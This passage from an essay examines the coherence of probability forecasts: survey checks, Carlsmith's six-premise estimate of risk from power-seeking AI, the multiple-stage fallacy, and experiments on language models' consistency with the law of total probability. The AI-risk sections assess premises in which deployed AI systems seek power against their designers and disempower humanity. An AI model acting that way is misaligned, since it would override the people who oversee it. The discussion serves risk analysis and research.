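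Some tests do work for medians. The overall median must lie between the lowest and highest scenario medians. And if a forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance, with median growth of 8% in that scenario, the overall chance of growth reaching 8% must be at least 20%, so the forecaster's overall 90th percentile can't be below 8%.

The survey included a coherence check and a process for updating answers. For labour force participation, the results after the check cover 60 of 69 economists, 47 of 52 AI experts and 34 of 38 superforecasters, but only 226 of 401 members of the public. The counts don't separate people who gave inconsistent answers from people removed for other reasons, and some people may have failed at first and then corrected themselves, so these aren't failure rates. Still, they suggest that specialists and practised forecasters handle such questions much better than the public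 does.

The check hardly changed the medians. The public's forecast for 2050 under rapid progress went from 57% to 57.7%, although the check removed nearly half of the respondents. At least on this question, inconsistent answers therefore do not seem to have come mainly from people with unusually high or low expectations. Extinction risk could be different, because a single coherent but extreme answer on that topic was enough to push a group average past its logical limit.

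## AI risk estimates built from several steps compared with direct estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute mostly asked about one condition at a time. Other estimates of AI risk multiply the probabilities of a series of conditions. If the same people also estimate the final outcome directly, comparing the two answers is another test of coherence, though a less strict one than the law of total probability.

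### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known multi-step estimate comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report by Joseph Carlsmith of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith argued that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 if six premises were all true, and he estimated the probability of each one, assuming the earlier ones were true. Superforecasters later estimated probabilities for the same premises.

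| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced skills, the ability to plan, and strategic awareness | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that would seek power against their designers' intentions are much easier to build than safe ones, and still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
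| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Stated overall probability | 5% | 1% |

Multiplying the six is valid because each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

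To see what the product leaves out, let the condition C be that all six premises are true. The catastrophe has then happened, so P(U|C) is 1, and the law of total probability becomes

P(U) = P(C) + P(not-C)P(U|not-C)

The chain gives only the probability of a catastrophe in which every premise holds. This is a lower bound on the total risk, and equals the total only if a catastrophe is impossible whenever a premise fails. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed the report, objected that the premises miss some scenarios, such as developers deploying systems that don't look attractive. Lifland estimated a 30% probability for the chain but about 35–40% for an existential catastrophe from AI by any route.

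In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, Carlsmith accepted that splitting a claim into stages raises real problems, but thought that leaving it whole could hide how many things have to happen for it to be true. He mentioned an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises. Using fewer premises doesn't help with catastrophes that happen even though a premise is false.

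Nine reviewers rated all six premises and gave an overall figure. For eight of them, the overall figure is within one percentage point of the product of their ratings. They probably multiplied the ratings to get it, so the match is little evidence that their direct judgements would have agreed. The exception was Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave 65% overall although his ratings multiply to 44%. He worried that dividing the argument into stages biases the answer.

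### The superforecasters' two answers

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, collected the superforecasters' ratings. At least ten of the original reviewers counted as AI experts and at least eight did not. The reviewers worked alone in September 2022, then debated the questions with other superforecasters on a shared platform. The published figures are medians of everyone's latest forecasts after a final round in May 2023.

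The superforecasters' median probability for all six premises together was 1%, about five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. Removing the last premise raises the product only to 0.5%, so disagreement about whether a loss of power counts as a catastrophe can't explain the difference. Routes to catastrophe that bypass these premises shouldn't explain it either, because the 1% is a forecast that all six premises are true.

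Carlsmith pointed out the mismatch but did not treat it as evidence of a bias. That caution seems right, because the product of the median estimates for each step can differ from the median of the forecasters' own products. Suppose three forecasters give two steps probabilities of 5% and 80%, 80% and 5%, and 5% and 5%. The median for each step is 5%, and the product of those medians is 0.25%. But the forecasters' own products are 4%, 4% and 0.25%, with a median of 4%. The product of the medians can also be higher than the median overall estimate. The nine reviewers' median estimates for the premises multiply to 9.6%, while the median of their overall estimates is 3.5%, even though almost all the reviewers were individually consistent. A fivefold mismatch between medians is therefore weak evidence that any superforecaster was incoherent.

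The superforecasters also gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, and a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200 if AGI arrived by 2070. Together these imply a risk of at least 2.4% by 2200, which is compatible with 1% by 2070 because it covers another 130 years. Their 40% for AGI is harder to reconcile with the 80% they gave the systems in Carlsmith's first premise by the same date. Both estimates could be right because the definitions differ, but Carlsmith wondered whether they differ enough to justify such a large gap.

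### Samotsvety's forecasts

Members of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) discussed Carlsmith's report section by section, but the group did not publish ratings of the premises. It did publish these forecasts from 11 members:

- 38% for an existential catastrophe from AI, if someone develops AGI by 2070
- 32% for AGI within 20 years, and 73% for AGI by 2100
- 25% for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, assuming that no other catastrophe comes before the relevant systems exist

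There is no figure for the group's probability of AGI by 2070, but it should lie between 32% and 73%. Multiplying that range by the 38% chance of catastrophe given AGI puts the lower bound on the risk of catastrophe between 12% and 28%. The group's 25% takeover forecast would fall below the bound only if the group put the probability of AGI by 2070 above 66%. Even then, the forecasts could be consistent, because the 38% has no deadline and includes catastrophes other than takeovers. For the five members who had not been heavily involved in effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk seriously, the bound is between 6% and 18%, and their takeover forecast was 14%.

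In a slightly closer comparison, the group gave transformative AI an 81% chance by 2100 if no catastrophe came first, but gave AGI only a 73% chance without that assumption. If the two terms meant the same thing, the forecasts would imply about a 10% chance that a catastrophe came first (1 − 73/81). A stricter definition of AGI could also explain the difference.

Samotsvety pooled the answers to each question by dropping the highest and lowest and taking the geometric mean of odds. This method can by itself create gaps between the multi-step and direct estimates, and these could be large because answers to the 38% question ranged from 4% to 98%. The figures show no clear inconsistency, but they could hardly have shown one unless the group's pooled answers had been much further apart.

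### The multiple-stage fallacy

If direct estimates do tend to be higher than estimates made by multiplying the probabilities of several steps, one explanation is that the multi-step method makes outcomes look too unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this the multiple-stage fallacy. In the main example, from August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination by listing six stages and giving each a 50% chance. After Trump passed the first four, this reasoning implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction-market odds were 74%.

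Yudkowsky blames three mistakes for multi-stage estimates that come out too low. When people estimate the later stages, they don't update enough on the earlier ones having happened. They leave out other ways of reaching the outcome. They also prefer middling probabilities for each stage, so adding stages can push the product as low as anyone likes.

The first mistake can have a large effect. Suppose a forecaster is unsure whether society will handle AI competently. If it does, each of four failures on the way to catastrophe has a 20% chance, and if it doesn't, each has an 80% chance. With even odds on competence, each failure considered alone has a 50% chance, and multiplying the four gives 6%. But each failure is evidence of incompetence, so the probability of the next one, given the earlier ones, should rise from 50% to 68%, then 76%, then 79%. Multiplying these four probabilities gives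 21%. The election experiment with Princeton students suggests that people update too little on events they only suppose.

*Multiple stage fallacy* judges Silver's overall forecast separately from the steps behind it. A low initial chance may have been reasonable, since Trump's nomination surprised many people. Six stages at 50% each give a total of 1.6%. If that total was right, and the last two stages had a combined chance of 74%, then the first four should have averaged 38% each. A chain can therefore have the right product while its conditional probabilities are badly wrong, and comparing the product with a direct estimate wouldn't expose the error.

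The preference for middling probabilities makes it hard to express a high estimate of risk as a chain of steps. Someone who thinks catastrophe is 90% likely has to assign an average of more than 98% to each of six steps, which sounds overconfident. The discussion of *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, an essay that argues in stages against near-certain doom, includes the example of a reader who expects things to go wrong with 90% probability at every stage. Over six stages, those probabilities would multiply to only 53%.

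The estimate also depends on whether the steps lead to catastrophe or to survival. Nate Soares, another of Carlsmith's reviewers, thought the argument should list what has to go right for humanity to survive. Multiplying six steps at 80% each gives 26%, which is the risk if the steps lead to catastrophe. If they are requirements for survival, 26% is the chance of survival and the risk is 74%.

However, *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* argues that breaking a risk into parts can also inflate the estimate when the parts are alternative routes to the same outcome. If someone lists ten independent routes to disaster and gives each a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is about 40%. If the right figure for each was 1%, the total should have been under 10%. This resembles the unpacking effect from the laboratory experiments.

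Direct estimates may also be too high, as the Dublin students' estimates of joint probabilities seemed to be. If forecasters make the same error when directly estimating the probability of a six-step chain, the product of their estimates for each step could be more accurate. A difference between the two results therefore doesn't by itself show that the step-by-step estimate is wrong.

Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* defends multi-step estimates against Yudkowsky, who had used Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics would work as an egregious example of the fallacy. Kaufman had already made each probability conditional on the earlier steps going well, and had found no alternative route likely enough to matter. Kaufman agrees, however, that it is hard to update fully on events that are only imagined. Businesses use similar chains to predict how many potential customers will buy something,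 and Kaufman thinks these do much better than guesses at the overall rate. But the success of these business forecasts is only modest evidence for chains like Carlsmith's, because businesses can count how many people pass each step and nobody has such counts for AI catastrophes.

### The dispute over "Dissolving AI Risk"

A health economist writing as Froolow entered the essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* in a contest run by the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that had put the risk of catastrophe, given AGI, at 15%. Froolow surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. Froolow adapted Carlsmith's premises for the survey, assuming that AGI would be invented and removing the 2070 deadline.

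| Step, assuming those above it | All 42 | 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a task that would be catastrophic | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gets inputs that let it do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 57.0% | 75.9% |
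| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Direct estimate | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The third step shows how much a multi-step estimate can leave out, because it excludes futures in which somebody gives AGI a catastrophic task. The full group's figures imply a 27% chance that the first two steps hold and somebody gives AGI such a task (0.972 × 0.728 × 0.375). The survey covered only out-of-control AI, so a disaster in those futures would count towards the total risk from AI but not towards the multi-step or direct estimate.

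Froolow ran 5,000 simulations rather than adopting the 18.7% as the answer. The simulations followed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to estimate the chance of alien civilisations. Each one picked a respondent's answer at random for each step, then multiplied the six answers. The geometric mean of odds across the results was 1.6%, while the ordinary mean was about 9.6%. More than half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, and Froolow concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world.

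Commenters objected that Froolow's results contradicted one another. Froolow had reported a 1.6% risk, but also a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk is above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the overall risk, so it can't be 1.6%. One critic asked Froolow to either say that the respondents' conditional probabilities were mostly too high or accept a risk well above 1.6%.

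A simpler case, which another commenter proposed, shows where the conflict comes from. You toss a fair coin and a biased one, and win if both land heads. The biased coin comes up heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with even odds on which. Your chance of winning is then either 1% or 49%:

- The ordinary mean is 25%, which is what the law of total probability requires.
- The geometric mean of odds is about 9%. But the half of cases with the favourable coin already contribute 24.5%, so 9% breaks the bound.

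If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, the bet gains $5 on average, but someone who mistakenly put the chance of winning at 9% would expect to lose about $11 and turn it down.

If the 1% and 49% were instead two people's forecasts of the same event, 9% would not contradict either, because no one person would believe that the two figures were equally likely to be correct. The geometric mean of odds is a respectable way to pool opinions. Froolow treated the simulations both as different people's opinions and as worlds we might live in. Under the second interpretation, they represent one person's uncertainty, which requires the ordinary mean.

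Froolow chose the critic's first option, replying that most respondents were wrong because they had given single numbers and ignored their uncertainty. On this view, a low probability at one step makes the product low, and a high one at another step can't make up for it. This is partly right. If each of two independent steps is equally likely to have a 20% or an 80% chance, the possible products are 4%, 16%, 16% and 64%. Three of the four are below 25%, but their mean is 25%, the same as multiplying 50% by 50%. Uncertainty about independent steps makes low-risk worlds more common without reducing the overall risk.

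Froolow also replied that the distribution mattered more than any average. A house with an estimated 10% yearly risk of fire might have an actual risk of 1% or 50%, depending on who wired it, and the owner should find out which before deciding what to do. That is a good reason to publish the whole distribution, but it doesn't justify 1.6% as the probability of catastrophe. Froolow later conceded that there was a reasonable case for the ordinary mean and expressed only a weak preference for the geometric mean.

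Mixing different people's answers creates a separate problem. If one person gives 10% at each of six steps and another gives 99%, multiplying each person's answers gives one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Choosing between the two people at random for each step gives an average of only 2.6%, because nearly every simulation includes at least one 10%. When Froolow multiplied each respondent's own answers instead, the ordinary mean rose from 9.6% to 17.3%, but the geometric mean rose only from 1.6% to 2.3%. Respondents who gave low probabilities for one step evidently tended to give low probabilities for others, and the simulations had discarded that pattern.

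### Whether direct estimates are higher than products

Direct estimates were higher than the products of the pooled steps in both groups that gave the two kinds of figure:

| Respondents | Product of pooled steps | Direct estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.2% | 1% | 4.8 |
| Froolow's full survey | 18.7% | 23.2% | 1.2 |
| Froolow's experts | 29.6% | 39.1% | 1.3 |

This is the direction the multiple-stage fallacy predicts, but the third row is a subset of the second, so there are only two independent groups. In Froolow's survey, respondents could also reasonably have given a higher direct answer if they thought AI might get out of control in ways the chain didn't cover.

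The survey's two figures could be similar without any respondent being consistent, although Froolow took their similarity as a sign that people's answers were consistent. The 18.7% multiplies answers that Froolow had already pooled for each step. Each person's own product gives a fairer comparison, and the geometric mean of those products was about 2.3%, a tenth of the direct figure. Some respondents must therefore have given direct answers far above their own products. Most people's direct answers may have been somewhat higher, or a few people may have had tiny products, which can sharply lower a geometric mean. Each product is only a lower bound on that person's direct estimate, so even a tenfold difference doesn't prove that anyone was incoherent.

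Froolow recruited respondents from readers of Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum who were willing to fill in a survey about AI catastrophe, so they were not a representative sample of any group of experts. Both groups answered versions of the same chain, because Froolow's search of two of those sites found only Carlsmith's model and ten reviews that put different numbers into it. The two comparisons therefore can't distinguish a general tendency of chains to understate risk from the effect of Carlsmith's choice of steps.

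## Experiments with language models as forecasters

Language models allow a cleaner test of coherence than people do. A researcher can put each question in a separate session, so the model can't see its other answers and adjust to match them. The same model answers every question and learns nothing between answers, so a gap between its conditional and unconditional forecasts can't come from averaging across respondents, differences between groups or new information. Any gap must come from chance, the wording or real inconsistency, and experiments can tell these apart. Models can also answer thousands of questions cheaply. Potash put 1,890 questions to Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, fast Anthropic model, for 62 cents.

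### A direct test of the law of total probability

Potash's study, from October 2026, tests the law itself on seven models. Each item gives the model some records from which it has to infer a hidden fact. In one item, three sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, but the records don't reveal which kind the *Vigoum Gazette* is. If the outcome is the closure and the condition is that the *Gazette* is careful, the correct answers are:

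- P(C) = 25.8%
- P(U|C) = 11.4%
- P(U|not-C) = 37.4%
- P(U) = 30.7%

The plant is less likely to close if the *Gazette* is careful, because the *Gazette* has reported that the plant will stay open. The first three answers imply the fourth, as they should.

Potash's residual is the log-odds of the model's direct answer minus the log-odds of the answer its other forecasts imply. If a model answered 35% directly but its other forecasts implied 30.7%, the residual would be about 0.2.

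Some items give every probability, so the model only has to calculate. Others use phrases such as "most sources are careful", so the model has to choose its own numbers. In the hardest items, the model has to judge whether a claim with several linked parts is true, given conflicting reports about the parts. Potash based these on real claims but replaced the names with invented ones so that models couldn't answer from memory.

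To separate noise from lasting inconsistency, Potash asked some questions in three wordings, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". Suppose one item has residuals of 0.3, 0 and −0.3, and another has 0.6, 0.3 and 0. Both vary equally with the wording, but the first averages zero and the second averages 0.3. An average of three noisy residuals still contains a third of the noise variance, so Potash subtracts that:

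persistent residual² = mean of (each item's average residual)² − noise² / 3

A model that is noisy but coherent scores about zero. The table gives the results in log-odds, except where marked.

| Model | Mean residual | Same in percentage points | Persistent residual | Noise from wording | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 500 |
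| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 1,100 |

The mean residual is the average absolute residual for one wording. The persistent residual gives extra weight to large residuals, so it can exceed the mean. It does for DeepSeek, which was almost exactly coherent on most items but consistently incoherent on a few. The persistent residual is clearly above zero for GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku, but the 95% interval includes zero for the other three models.

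Gemini and GLM have the same mean residual for different reasons. GLM's residuals mostly scatter around zero as the wording changes, so averaging its answers over several wordings should remove much of the inconsistency. Gemini's residuals scatter around values other than zero, so asking again wouldn't help.

The models also have no common bias. On average, Haiku's direct answers were 0.14 higher than its implied ones, and Gemini's were 0.11 lower. If naming a condition led models to account for possibilities they had otherwise left out, as the theory of unpacking suggests it does for people, direct answers should generally have been lower than implied ones. Even within one model, most of the persistent inconsistency varied from item to item, so a fixed correction could not remove it.

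Residuals were much larger on harder items. On the simpler items that stated every probability, no model's mean residual was above 0.055. On the linked claims with only verbal evidence, the mean ranged from 0.16 for GPT to 0.80 for Haiku. Haiku's residual was only 0.11 on verbal items about diagnosing a faulty pump, so vague evidence was not enough by itself to produce a large residual. The largest residuals came from items that combined vague evidence with a chain of linked claims, as a forecast of AI catastrophe also does.

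Potash also included questions about interventions, where the law of total probability needs a different form. The seven models made two clear errors in 70 comparisons, one each by DeepSeek and GLM. Both gave the figure for batteries that technicians had happened to charge at a given speed, when the question was about charging any battery at that speed. Current models therefore seem able to distinguish conditional from causal questions, at least when a table supplies all the numbers and the question is explicit.

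### Inconsistency as a warning of error

Potash's items have known answers, so the study can also check whether inconsistent answers are less accurate. Within each model, the size of the residual correlated with the error in the direct answer at between 0.40 and 0.62. Answers with a residual above 0.5 had 2.2 to 4.8 times the average error of answers with a residual of 0.1 or less.

Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because when two answers are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. If the errors in the direct and implied answers were independent, normally distributed and equally large, the correlation would be between 0.4 and 0.5 even if inconsistency had no further connection to poor reasoning. The residual is still a useful warning, because a user can calculate it without knowing the truth.

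The residual doesn't show whether the direct or the implied forecast is more accurate. When it was above 0.5, the implied forecast was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Haiku. Across all items, the implied forecast was closer in 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model, so replacing direct forecasts with implied ones would usually make them slightly worse.

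On items that stated every probability, the models' conditional forecasts had about half the error of their forecasts of the condition (0.07 against 0.13 in log-odds). This resembles the experiment with coloured shapes, in which Princeton students judged conditional probabilities well. On verbal items, the difference nearly disappeared.

Models that reasoned longer were not more coherent. The two most coherent models wrote the least before answering, and DeepSeek, which wrote the most, was the third most coherent. Models differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared the three wordings of each question within each model. The wording that produced more reasoning did not lead to more coherent forecasts than the others. However, Potash did not run the same model at several reasoning settings, which would be a stronger test. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites an experiment by Tak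 and colleagues in which models that used additional reasoning obeyed the axioms of rational choice substantially better. Those axioms concern preferences between gambles, so both results could be right.

### Guaranteed profits on stock forecasts

In September 2026, Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on questions about share prices. Each model saw a stock's daily returns for the previous 60 trading days, usually without the company's name. It then forecast whether the next day's return, divided by the stock's recent standard deviation, would fall within a given set of ranges. The four ranges were below −1, between −1 and 0, between 0 and 1, and above 1. Each of the 14 possible sets of one, two or three ranges was a separate question in a separate session.

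A linear program, a standard method for finding the best solution under a set of constraints, then finds the bets at the model's stated probabilities that guarantee the largest profit for a total stake of 1. In one case, a model gave 40% to a return between −1 and 0, 38.33% to one between 0 and 1, and 81.67% to one between −1 and 1. The parts add up to only 78.33%. Buying a third of a bet on each part and selling a third of a bet on the whole earns 0.011 whatever the stock does.

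This method detects every inconsistency among the 14 answers, whereas the law of total probability tests only one equation. But all the questions are unconditional, so the experiment does not show whether the models' conditional forecasts would be consistent with their unconditional ones.

The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B's typical set of answers could be made coherent by moving each answer by at most about 0.2 percentage points, while Mistral's would need changes of up to 20 points. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some of the models had training data from after the forecast dates, which could have improved their accuracy, but GPT-OSS-120B was released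 before the first forecast date.

Andrews and Sarkar then tested what makes GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts less coherent. Asking about combinations of events for two stocks raised the average profit by 0.0024, more than the entire profit in the basic test. They also compared sets of eight questions that differed in how closely the events were related. Sets in which the joint events added up exactly to one of the single events, as in the law of total probability, were less coherent by 0.001 for pairs of stocks and 0.002 for pairs of days. Some increase in incoherence is natural because the forecasts have an extra equation to satisfy.

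The profit was also higher for distant dates. It was between 0.007 and 0.008 for questions about a single day's return two, five or ten years later, roughly four times the next-day figure. It did not rise steadily from two years to ten, so the greater length and complexity of these questions may have mattered more than how distant the dates were.

### Changing how the questions are asked

In Andrews and Sarkar's study, GPT-OSS-120B's coherence depended heavily on irrelevant remarks. They added one of seven notes from the person requesting the forecast, such as a mention of having had coffee that morning. Most of the notes made the answers significantly less coherent, and the worst raised the guaranteed profit about tenfold. The two most harmful were an expression of optimism about the stock and a statement that the person knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%.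 A remark that the person's phone battery was at 70% also had an effect.

A model could react to such a remark and remain coherent, for example by shifting every forecast in the stock's favour. Anchoring would explain why its forecasts become incoherent instead. If every answer moves a tenth of the way towards the 70%, a forecast of 20% for an event becomes 25% and the forecast of 80% for its opposite becomes 79%, for a total of 104%.

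Other changes had mixed effects:

| Change to the question | Effect on guaranteed profit |
|---|---|
| Show how often past returns fell in each range | Lower |
| Tell the model to count past returns, start from those proportions and then use judgement | Much higher |
| Name the company | Slightly higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline | Much higher |
| Average the answers from up to five identical requests | Slightly lower |
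| Ask about an event and its opposite together | Lower |
| Ask about two loosely related events together | Higher |
| Ask about all 14 events together | Almost zero |

Relevant information could therefore do as much harm as irrelevant remarks. A headline may be useful for forecasting, but a model that reinterprets it in each session can weigh it differently.

Averaging repeated answers helped little because the answers varied little. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times in 95% of cases. This is compatible with Potash's finding that some models are noisy, because Potash changed the wording, while Andrews and Sarkar repeated the same request. A model can give stable answers to identical text and still change its answers when the wording changes slightly. Averaging is therefore more likely to reduce noise if the wording is varied too.

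Asking about all 14 events together reduced the profit to about what rounding would produce. The model evidently can make its forecasts consistent when it sees them side by side. But that consistency is weaker evidence of a settled view, because the model may have adjusted some answers until they added up instead of working out a single distribution first. The same caution applies to the superforecasters whose spreadsheet displayed their earlier answers.

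### Older models on real forecasting questions

The experiments described above used artificial records and stock returns. In December 2024, Paleka and colleagues instead used the kinds of questions that appear on forecasting sites. They took some from Metaculus and Manifold and generated others from news articles, then had a language model combine them into related sets for ten consistency checks. Each forecaster was a language model with a particular prompt, and it answered every question separately.

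A set of forecasts failed if a trader could guarantee a profit of at least 0.01 against the logarithmic market maker. The invented extinction forecaster, at 0.013, would narrowly fail. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed 47% of the total-probability checks that used questions from forecasting sites and 45% of those that used questions from news articles. On the measure that compares forecasts with samples of simulated futures, it failed 69% and 63%, respectively.

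GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper model that answered without writing out its reasoning, failed only 27% of the total-probability checks based on news articles. As in Potash's study, the model that reasoned more was not more coherent.

GPT-4o-mini did much worse on a different check, which compares P(C) × P(U|C) with a direct forecast of P(U and C), failing it 88% of the time. Results on this check were also more closely related to accuracy. The table shows how strongly forecasters' average violations correlated with their Brier scores. Lower Brier scores are better, so a positive correlation means that more coherent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

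| Check | Measure | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of total probability | Guaranteed profit | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Law of total probability | Simulated futures | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| P(C) × P(U\|C) against the joint forecast | Guaranteed profit | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(C) × P(U\|C) against the joint forecast | Simulated futures | 0.87 | 0.69 |

These figures are rough because they come from at most 15 forecasters, several of which were the same model with different prompts. A measured correlation of 0.20 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.35 and 0.65. The correlation of 0.92 is less likely to be due to chance, and it is well above the 0.55 correlation between the forecasters' Brier scores on the same questions and their error rates on a general knowledge exam.

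A likely reason for the difference is that bad forecasters can easily satisfy the law of total probability. Paleka and colleagues point out that someone who answers 50% to every question passes that check. The same person fails the joint check, because 50% × 50% is 25%, not 50%. More generally, answers too close to 50% tend to satisfy the law but make joint forecasts too high. The Dublin students' judgements of the weather showed the same pattern.

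Potash's results conflict with the weak correlation for total probability. Across the seven models in that study, rankings by mean residual and by average error have a correlation of about 0.8. Seven models are too few to settle the matter, but the choice of conditions could explain the conflict. In Potash's items, the hidden fact always changes the probability of the outcome by at least 10 points. One of Paleka and colleagues' examples asks whether the space industry's annual revenue will exceed $1 trillion, conditional on whether Democrats win the House of Representatives. A forecaster can pass the check without any reasoning by ignoring that condition and giving the same probability all three times.

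Zhu and Griffiths found human-like errors in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA 2. The models' joint forecasts added up to too much, and the larger model in each family made smaller errors. When the same question was repeated, the models' answers varied most near 50%, as people's do. Zhu and Griffiths suggest that training a model to predict the next word makes it behave like the Bayesian sampler, which combines limited evidence with a prior assumption. They didn't ask the models for conditional forecasts, and they acknowledge that their results fit the rival noise model just as well.

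Newer models have largely stopped making the simplest errors. In *OptimismBench* (2026), five recent models rated a combination of events as more likely than one of its parts in 0% to 10% of English-language items. Potash found that the probabilities models gave to a complete set of alternatives typically added up to within two points of 100%. A model can pass both tests and still violate the law of total probability, because the first only requires that a combination be rated no more likely than its part, and the second involves no conditional forecasts.

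### Correcting a model's answers with related questions

Paleka and colleagues also built ArbitrageForecaster, a system designed to repair inconsistent forecasts. Given a question, it generates related ones and gets forecasts for all of them from an ordinary model. It then finds the coherent set of forecasts that would earn the largest guaranteed profit against the originals, and returns the corrected forecast for the original question. They tested the system with GPT-4o-mini, repeating the correction up to four times. Each version used one type of consistency check, except one that combined two. The table shows the results of the single-check versions for news questions.

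| Check used for the correction | Failures on that check, before and after | Brier score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 43% → 9% | 0.185 → 0.201 |
| Two wordings of the same question | 27% → 3% | 0.185 → 0.175 |
| Law of total probability | 27% → 20% | 0.185 → 0.173 |

The forecasts became more consistent on the check the system used, but not reliably more accurate. Correcting for opposites made them less accurate and raised failures on the joint check from 88% to 96%. The other two corrections improved accuracy slightly, perhaps only because they draw on more answers. For two wordings of one question, the corrected forecast is the geometric mean of the odds from the two answers. The total-probability correction improved accuracy only in the first round, although each later round introduced a new condition.

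The system's forecasts can remain inconsistent because it corrects each one using a different set of related questions. Suppose a model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a rewording of it, and 70% to a rewording of the rewording. Correcting the first forecast with the second gives about 55%, and correcting the second with the third gives about 65%, so they are still ten points apart. Repeating the process can bring them together, but the number of requests grows quickly. With all ten checks, one round would take 49 requests per question, and four rounds would take 49⁴, or nearly six million. Paleka and colleagues put the cost per question at about $0.02 for one round and $2,500 for four.

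### Training models to be coherent

Training could avoid these costs by making the model's first answer more coherent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes an eight-billion-parameter model trained on about 50,000 questions from news articles and 2,000 from Metaculus. The training rewarded correct answers and good Brier scores, but not consistency. The model still became more consistent overall on Paleka and colleagues' questions about events up to 2028, although its forecasts for events and their opposites became less consistent. The overall improvement is 44% on the profit measure and 19% on the simulated-futures measure in the main text, but 15% and 4% in the appendix, so its size is unclear.

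Training for accuracy therefore also made forecasts somewhat more coherent, but using ArbitrageForecaster to make forecasts coherent did not reliably make them more accurate. This makes sense if a better understanding of the events tends to improve both accuracy and coherence, because adjusting probabilities to fit together does not add to that understanding.

The other route is to reward coherence directly. Andrews proposes using the guaranteed profit from the linear program as a penalty during training. This method doesn't require knowing how the events turned out, so it could use questions about the distant future. The penalty would also cover every inconsistency among the chosen events, which makes it harder for a model to avoid by learning a few tricks. Andrews recommends giving the model a fixed role within each batch of questions, because answers given in different roles needn't agree.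 The proposal covers unconditional forecasts, so training on conditional ones would require adding bets that are called off if the condition fails.

Several experiments have trained models to be more coherent. Andrews cites a 2023 study in which Betz and Richardson improved small models with their own outputs, and a 2026 study in which Kim and colleagues reduced inconsistencies in how models' beliefs change as they draw new samples. *Self-CTRL* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to a simpler kind of consistency. A model simulates flips of imaginary biased coins and states each coin's bias, and it is rewarded when the stated bias matches its flips. None of these experiments directly trains a model to make forecasts that obey the law of total probability.

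LawZero, an AI safety nonprofit, has proposed a Scientist AI with a Predictor that can estimate a probability directly or by averaging its estimates under different possible explanations, weighted by how likely each explanation is. The law of total probability requires the two results to agree, and LawZero's training objective penalises inconsistencies among the probabilities of the explanations. Potash designed the seven-model test to see how close ordinary models already come to this agreement. For models like Gemini 3.8 Flash, the persistent gaps between the two estimates suggest that the individual probabilities are inconsistent, so averaging over more explanations would not remove the gaps.

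A model trained only for coherence can become coherent without becoming accurate. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to do well on the checks without forecasting any better, and they suggest having a second model search for questions on which the first is likely to fail. Andrews likewise presents the penalty as an addition to other kinds of training.

### Applying the results to questions about AI

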